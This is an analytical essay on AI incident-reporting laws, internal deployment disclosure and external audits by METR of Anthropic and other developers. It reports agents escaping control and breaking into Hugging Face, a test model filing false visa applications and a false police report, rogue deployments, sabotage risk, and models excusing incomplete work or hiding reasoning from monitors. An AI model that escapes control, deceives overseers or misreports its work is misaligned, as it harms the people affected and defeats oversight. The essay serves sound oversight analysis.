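| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
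| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | The chain of events, root cause, patterns found in monitoring after release, and corrective measures |
| Later reports | The company may amend its report | The same | Updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Reader | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |

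Both American laws also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's wording on when the 72 hours begin is useful because a company in California might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating.

A deadline only helps if the event counts as an incident in the first place. The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces from SB 53, which New York's bill repeats, cover four kinds of event:

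- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

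Under SB 53, a model can escape its developer's control, break into another company and steal data without this counting as a critical safety incident, as long as nobody is hurt and the damage stays below the catastrophic level. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. The law's deception category comes closest, but OpenAI would have had to conclude both that its agents had deceived it to get around its controls and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better, although it is less clear how the Code applies to an unreleased model in a test outside Europe.

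Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to change the law so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. By serious incidents, OpenAI meant conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not harm that a model does through a website open to everyone.

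A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, defines a critical safety incident much more widely. It includes loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and unauthorised access to its weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, concludes that any escape from a test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. The bill does not define loss of control in the same passage, so companies might still dispute whether a brief escape qualifies. A wide definition would also produce many reports of minor escapes, and officials would need time and expertise to find the important ones. But they would make that selection themselves, whereas under SB 53 the company selects first.

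### The federal demand of October 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that a model also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. Neither the visa applications nor the false police report clearly meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

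The task force responded that AI companies have a national security duty to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that doing so is not voluntary. It also warned that it would not tolerate delays. However, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account, the report of the demand did not specify how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

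The demand appears to have had no legal force of its own, since none of these accounts identifies a statute, regulation or order behind it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement did not specify the group's authority, and that the safety accord AI executives signed in September was voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Clayton said in an interview on 17 October that the incidents showed why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the task force had not already created a binding rule. It has 120 days to make recommendations, until early February 2027.

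Companies may still comply, because the government buys from them and could regulate them, and because one of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own legal powers. Federal guidance could also become binding through state law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting guidance in place of its own rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this route would break California law if it failed to follow the federal guidance. A federal demand that doesn't define an incident would be unlikely to qualify.

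### Systems the authority does not know about

Most of these duties depend on a model's release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless that party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it from February to write the software that trains its successor, and releases it in September, the transparency report is due in September. Before then the state should receive some quarterly summaries about internal use, but the Act does not require a list of the models in use. If a summary does not mention the new model, an official cannot tell whether the company has assessed it, and may not know that it exists.

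*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares how the laws handle this problem. Both American states require frameworks to cover models used "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York's register will identify developers but not their internal systems. Officials in both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test data, and they have no independent way to verify the summaries. The EU Act may cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal system, the main document is the company's general framework.

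Internal systems also change more often, because no customers depend on a stable version. Companies may remove safeguards they would keep in a public product, or give a system access to their code and the power to start training runs. A system summarized in March may work quite differently by May, and neither state specifies which changes require an update before the next summary. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and model weights, but only once they knew which company to investigate.

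Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should disclose. They focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure, and they include models that are also available to the public. This is sensible, since a public model can be more dangerous inside the company if staff have given it more access. The proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

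- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests relevant to automating AI research, and the share of the company's internal computing for running models that it uses.
- **Use:** the tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, whether it has tried to make the model fool the monitors, and how the model performs on tests for misalignment.
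- **Governance:** prohibited uses, who has access, how staff report problems, and how the company reviews its rules.

They suggest updating the test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they acknowledge that the most capable models may soon do too well on some tests for the scores to be informative. They also acknowledge that competitors could learn about a company's research plans from the disclosures and might speed up their own work in response, and that attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to avoid the safeguards. To reduce these risks, they propose publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

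That answer works less well for facts that would embarrass the company in front of the regulator. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosing them still benefits the company, because it can then deal with a problem before it becomes an incident. But the company could fix the problem without telling anyone, which is a good reason to make the disclosures compulsory, starting with a list of the internal models they cover.

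### What penalties can and cannot deter

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty applies only to them, and only the state's Attorney General can pursue it. New York has a similar ban and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

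These rules give companies a good reason not to invent a test result. They also cover some omissions, because a true statement can still be misleading. The hypothetical company that shortened its hacking test published only the second, lower result, and the Attorney General could argue that this misled readers about whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company could say that the team's leader sincerely thought the shorter test was more realistic. The Attorney General would also have to find out about the earlier run.

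One way to find problems is to compare what a company publishes with what it files in confidence. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns companies that they can get into trouble over either. But the easiest way to keep two documents consistent is to write little in both. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on false or misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. They can avoid it in interviews and blog posts, but a framework or transparency report has to address the topics the law lists. Even there, a sentence such as "we assessed the risk and consider it low" would satisfy a lenient reader and be very hard to prove false.

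Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can also encourage vague promises. A promise to "consider the results carefully" is almost impossible to break, whereas a company would clearly break a promise to delay release if a model succeeds in more than 20 of 100 runs by releasing it anyway. Similarly, a company can truthfully report no critical safety incidents after a serious break-in if the break-in falls outside the legal definition.

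Penalties for false statements are least effective when a company never runs a test. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise. It might breach its own framework, but only if the framework promised that assessment. The company may then know less about its model than a more careful competitor does, yet have fewer problems on record.

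The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest at which the penalties can apply, takes in about $9.6 million a week. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is less than a day's revenue for that company. If the company put the chance of detection at one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, far less than it might lose by delaying a release for a week. Several violations would cost more, and the damage a public lawsuit would do to the company's reputation is also a deterrent.

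Penalties would be more effective if the law required companies to report definite facts. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring a company to state what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert had reviewed. The company could still lie, but an official who obtained the change logs could work out the true figure.

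## External reviews and audits: what outsiders are shown and who decides what is published

Developers sometimes let outsiders see internal records without a legal order. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, but other reviewers have read internal papers, questioned staff and tested unreleased models. The developer decides what to show reviewers and usually has some say over what they publish.

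METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, publishes detailed accounts of how it carries out such reviews. From these, readers can work out what the reviewers saw and what the company could withhold.

### The review of Anthropic's pilot report

In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report on 28 October with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

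The report's three general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. It also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that each added little risk.

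METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft, and ran for about two months. Anthropic supplied non-public evidence in three forms:

- **Existing internal papers.** These included the full text of the report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.
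- **Written answers** to METR's questions.
- **Interviews and calls** with staff.

The test data and threshold evidence are not equal in value to the staff's answers as evidence. Anthropic produced the data and threshold evidence for its own decisions before the review began, while its staff wrote the answers knowing that METR would use them to judge the report. But METR could choose the questions, and the earlier material may not cover the point a reviewer cares about.

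### The assurance checklist

Near the start, METR sent Anthropic ten assumptions it wanted to make and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the model had never deliberately done badly on tests during its training. Several concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reviewers read this text for signs of bad intentions, so they need to know whether training has taught the model to keep such signs out of it.

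In one catch-all item, Anthropic had to say whether it knew of anything else it had not shared that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. A question like this makes it harder to mislead by omission. A company can leave out an awkward test result without making a false statement, but not if it also confirms that it left out nothing essential. Still, nothing in METR's account suggests a legal penalty for a wrong answer, and METR could not publish the answers, so an outsider who later learned of an omission could not check it against what Anthropic had said.

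To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, since anyone who knew an answer was wrong might object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, so that their accounts would be independent. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

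One interview is a weak check. Suppose one in ten of the relevant staff knew of something that contradicted the checklist. An interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and ten interviews would still have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Volunteers are not a random sample, and it is hard to say which way this would bias the result.

The follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error concerned the company's own training process and affected how much readers should trust its monitoring. No outsider could have found it by testing the finished model, and Anthropic might not have found it if METR had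 accepted the first answer.

Anthropic shared with METR its estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into one model than another, but METR could not verify them directly.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Such a complaint would help a reviewer decide what to examine. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety framework related to sabotage risks. This answer was somewhat narrower than the question, because an employee might think the report misleading without believing that anyone had broken the framework. Anthropic also could not know about employees who had kept their doubts to themselves or taken them elsewhere.

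### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without its planned redactions and asked for public comment on them. METR assessed them in four respects:

- **Scope:** what sort of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
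- **Materiality:** whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be reasonably sure that nothing else had been cut. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the removed material about how the models differed, and the final report included more detail on this.

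The materiality test is the most useful to a regulator, because a company can have a good commercial reason to remove a passage that is essential to its argument.

### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. The total fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have gone.

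Part of this was real correction, as with the chain of thought. It made the report more accurate and taught Anthropic something about its own model. METR still disagreed on some points, mainly because it thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in readable text. But it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The revisions also make it harder to judge how well Anthropic assesses risk without help. The company finished the published report after two months of expert criticism, and most of its later decisions will not get that much attention. A regulator who wants to know how reliable Anthropic's own judgement is would learn more from the draft written before those two months, although a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier versions. METR also ended up assessing a document it had helped to improve, which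 can make any reviewer more lenient.

An author can deal with a criticism by finding new evidence, but also by deleting the sentence or wording it more cautiously, so fewer issues do not always mean a better argument. Anthropic settled some of METR's criticisms in conversation or separate correspondence, where readers could not follow the reasoning.

### What changed in the 2026 reviews

METR made these changes much easier to follow the next year. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Anthropic shared a report on 11 February, METR responded with a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the version it had first received.

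The second review lists the issues that had been removed: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already partly settled. In one significant issue, METR had objected that Anthropic, in its central argument, considered mainly reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. In the other, METR had asked for clearer, testable claims about which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

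The number of disagreements is a poor measure of safety, as one of the minor issues shows. METR had observed that Opus 4.6 often seemed to make excuses for incomplete work, for example by calling a result "directionally correct", and had cited this to dispute a sentence in Anthropic's report about whether the model tried to obscure what it was doing. The second review does not list this issue as a disagreement, but its appendix on misaligned conduct still includes the behaviour.

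METR also marked issues that private correspondence had resolved. For example, it had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained and METR dropped the point, but the public learned only that an explanation existed. Anthropic also disclosed privately that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

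Some of the best criticism needed no private access. Anthropic's report relied heavily on a staff survey in which none of 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR pointed out that, according to the published system card, three of them had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up. Anyone who read both documents could have noticed this. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five participants, though it could not tell how much.

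METR examined all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and thought that disclosing the removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding, although it believed that some information from one of them could safely be published. But it did not review whether Anthropic should have included the other facts it had shared privately. When a company leaves a fact out of its report from the start, there is no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

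Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review but did not do so. METR reports changing only the wording of one minor issue, to protect confidential information. Throughout the review, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was conducting one. This was a safeguard, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

In May METR (2026) went further and found that part of a different Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only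 because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of such automation since the model's release, suggested the model was not capable enough.

A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but quite misleading, because METR's reassuring finding about the model did not extend to the company's reasoning. The Opus 4.6 sabotage review has a milder version of the same problem. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and nobody deciding whether to release a new model has that kind of evidence.

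METR has examined systems as well as risk reports. According to its *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

### Four companies in one report

Outsiders can review a developer's document only if the developer writes one. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI. The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concerns rogue deployments, meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

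Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

This was a considerable advance because METR could examine models before release, which most of the statutory reports do not cover. It also assessed how companies used their models internally instead of checking one product, and it planned to repeat the assessment at intervals, regardless of new releases. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

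METR concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR says companies could redact or anonymise their own information, and that it noted this only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies it assesses.

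Leaving out claims that are hard to defend is normal caution, but METR appears to have applied it to unflattering claims in particular. If a reviewer drops weak criticisms but keeps weak praise, the published report will be too favourable even though every sentence in it is sound.

### How silent exit distorts the picture

Any company could also withdraw from the exercise, without the public being told, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that stage, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn.

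Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and five of them have serious problems. Three of those five withdraw when they see their private reports, and the other seven companies stay. The public then reads about seven companies, two of which have serious problems. That is 29 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. More generally, if a share *p* of companies has serious problems, a fraction *a* of those companies stays and a fraction *b* of the others stays, the share with problems in the published report will be

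*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This equals *p* only if *a* and *b* are the same. If companies leave for reasons unrelated to their results, such as fear of leaks, the report would cover fewer companies but would not be biased in this way. Readers cannot tell which has happened, because they don't know how many companies started. METR's report names four companies, which is consistent with no withdrawals or with several.

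A company's option to leave a review can affect the report even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who knows the company may leave has a reason to avoid a dispute over a redaction, especially if the reviewer would lose months of work.

These pressures all favour reassuring conclusions, so METR's worrying findings deserve more trust than its comforting ones. METR reported that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, even though companies could remove information or leave the process. It also reported that these deployments would not be robust, but this is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because a company with more capable agents or worse security might be missing from the review.

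A simple remedy is to announce the participants before the work begins, so that outsiders would notice if a company left. This would probably make companies more reluctant to join, which is presumably why METR offered participants in a pilot the option of leaving without public notice. That concession was reasonable to get four competitors to take part the first time, but it becomes harder to justify each time METR repeats the exercise.

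### When most of the evidence stays private

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

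Access to unreleased models changed the result. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, and it attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It noted that the employees had put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

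Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

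That is a serious argument, and the redactions do not obviously favour Anthropic, since METR's published conclusion was alarming. But the public has to take that conclusion largely on trust. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its mind several times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Other researchers therefore cannot check the part of the report METR was least sure about.

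In 2025, redactions under Anthropic's right to redact removed only a few technical details. A year later, redactions under the same kind of right removed most of the key evidence because the subject was more sensitive. An agreement to respect a reviewer's conclusions is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the public will see. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to give it the unredacted version.

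### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to compare an audit of this depth with a few weeks of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
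| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risk across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

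METR's 2025 pilot review seems to belong at the first level because it covered only two models and relied on checklist answers that METR could barely verify. The Frontier Risk Report examined companies more broadly, as the second level calls for, but the companies still supplied much of the information about their own practices. Even an excellent audit today could not rule out deliberate deception.

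Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models, and to have access to staff and records of decisions. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. DeepMind's safety case lacked such conditions. An AI company may change a model or its safeguards within days, so a dated certificate without these conditions could mislead people for months.

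Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that review AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would gain influence if audits became standard. These authors also know the practical obstacles better than most people, and some of their proposals would constrain auditors. For example, they propose an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

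### Laws and pledges

The reviews described so far were voluntary. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, requires independent audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, so a developer could comply by disclosing that none were.

A company that is legally required to have an audit can't quietly refuse one. The requirement doesn't guarantee a good audit, though, because a company free to choose its auditor can look for one that asks few questions. The statute or regulator therefore has to decide who qualifies as an auditor, what records auditors can demand, and what standard they apply.

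At the federal level there were only promises. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord signed at the White House in September commits companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could keep this promise by hiring an evaluator to run some tests, without letting anyone inspect its records against a standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply outside the settings in which researchers ran the tests.

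Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic intends to give them access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training and talk to staff. An embedded evaluator might hear about an abandoned test or an argument over a release as it happens, while a reviewer who arrives later with a checklist would have to think to ask about it.

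### Who pays, who appoints and who may publish

An auditor can be independent of a company in some respects but not others. The company can give up control over payment but keep control over publication, or the reverse, and the arrangements so far differ in this way.

| Arrangement | Who pays the reviewer | Who chose the reviewer | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | Redaction, and a veto over publication |
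| Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR ran the exercise; each company decided whether to join | Disclosure of its own non-public information, and silent exit |
| METR's report of November 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information |
| Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled when Anthropic announced it |

**Payment.** Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead the evaluation at Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for it directly and was already Accenture's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a deal under which they now run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The concern is reasonable, because a critical report could lose Accenture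 business worth much more than the evaluation fee.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it free use of their models. METR reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't rely on income from any single evaluation to pay its staff. But it still needs developers to give it access, and its Frontier Risk Report shows that this dependence can affect what it writes. Donations are also an uncertain way to fund annual audits of every frontier developer. A regulator could instead collect a fee from developers and pay the auditors itself, much as New York will charge large developers for its new office.

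A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a demanding one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A company could still pay for its audit if the regulator assigned the audit firm.

A body within the company's own governance could also make the choice. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not yet done so. METR later reviewed two sections of the company's report. A power to appoint a reviewer gives no protection if its holder can choose not to use it, but a law could remove that choice by fixing when a review must take place.

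In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

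Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

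Anthropic's distinction awkwardly gives more freedom to evaluators with an established relationship, who have more to lose by damaging it, than to newcomers, who can publish only with approval. OpenAI's rule is better, though its value depends on who decides whether a redaction is "major". If the evaluator decides, and can also name the conclusion that the missing material supports, readers at least know which conclusion they can't fully check.

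The companies have good reason to worry about secrets. Embedded evaluators could carry valuable information to a rival, and an evaluator's security may fail. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, the protections under discussion included barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having employees watch embedded teams. The bar seems fairly harmless if there are plenty of qualified evaluators. Watching the teams could discourage staff from speaking freely, so an evaluator should insist on private interviews.

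Staff may be cautious even when no observer is present. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

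Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice. If METR asked OpenAI the question it asked Anthropic about whistleblowing and was told that nobody had complained, that could mean that staff had no concerns or that they were afraid to raise them.

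## Orders from regulators and legislators to hand over documents

If a developer refuses to show METR something, METR can complain or leave, but it cannot force the developer to comply. The European Commission was in much the same position until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. According to The Next Web, the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. The Commission's powers to demand information and access took effect on 2 August, so a company that refuses now risks a fine.

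A legal order lets an authority choose the questions, though the company still searches its own files and writes the answers. The authority can ask only for information relevant to the law it enforces. The EU asks whether companies have complied with the AI Act. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI safety law to enforce, so it asks whether companies have wronged consumers.

### Requests for information under Article 91

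Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply information. According to the legal website Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the AI Office wanted to know whether a company had tested a model properly before giving it access to the internet, it would cite Article 91 as the legal basis. It would say that it was checking compliance with Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It might then ask for the test plans, every result and the names of any outside evaluators within four weeks. Because the request states its purpose, the company can object to questions unrelated to Article 55. The company's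 lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for its contents.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling for failing to supply information, €7.5 million or 1 per cent. But Mondaq links those figures to a different offence, misleading national authorities or certification bodies about AI systems, and Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, supports that reading. A company with a turnover of €500 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million for one bad answer, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

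The ban on incomplete answers may matter more than the size of the fine. The hypothetical company that shortened its hacking test could defend its system card by saying the figure of 17 was true. But if the Commission had asked for every result of that test, an answer that gave only the 17 would be incomplete, whether or not it misled anyone. To fine the company, the Commission would have to find out about the earlier run and show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it would not have to show that the model was dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine.

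### Whether Article 91 reaches internal emails

Article 91 covers the documentation that companies must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It does not mention emails. Emails are rarely part of the required documentation, because employees seldom write them to meet those requirements, but they can count as additional information. The Act refers to "assessing" compliance, and an email that shows a breach is as useful for that as one that shows compliance. Mondaq's paraphrase, information necessary to "demonstrate compliance", could wrongly suggest that a company need only supply evidence in its own favour.

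The Commission can therefore demand internal emails if it can explain why it needs them. It could easily justify asking for the messages in which staff decided whether an escape was a serious incident, because Article 55 requires companies to report such incidents. It would have much more trouble justifying a demand for everything the safety team wrote in 2026.

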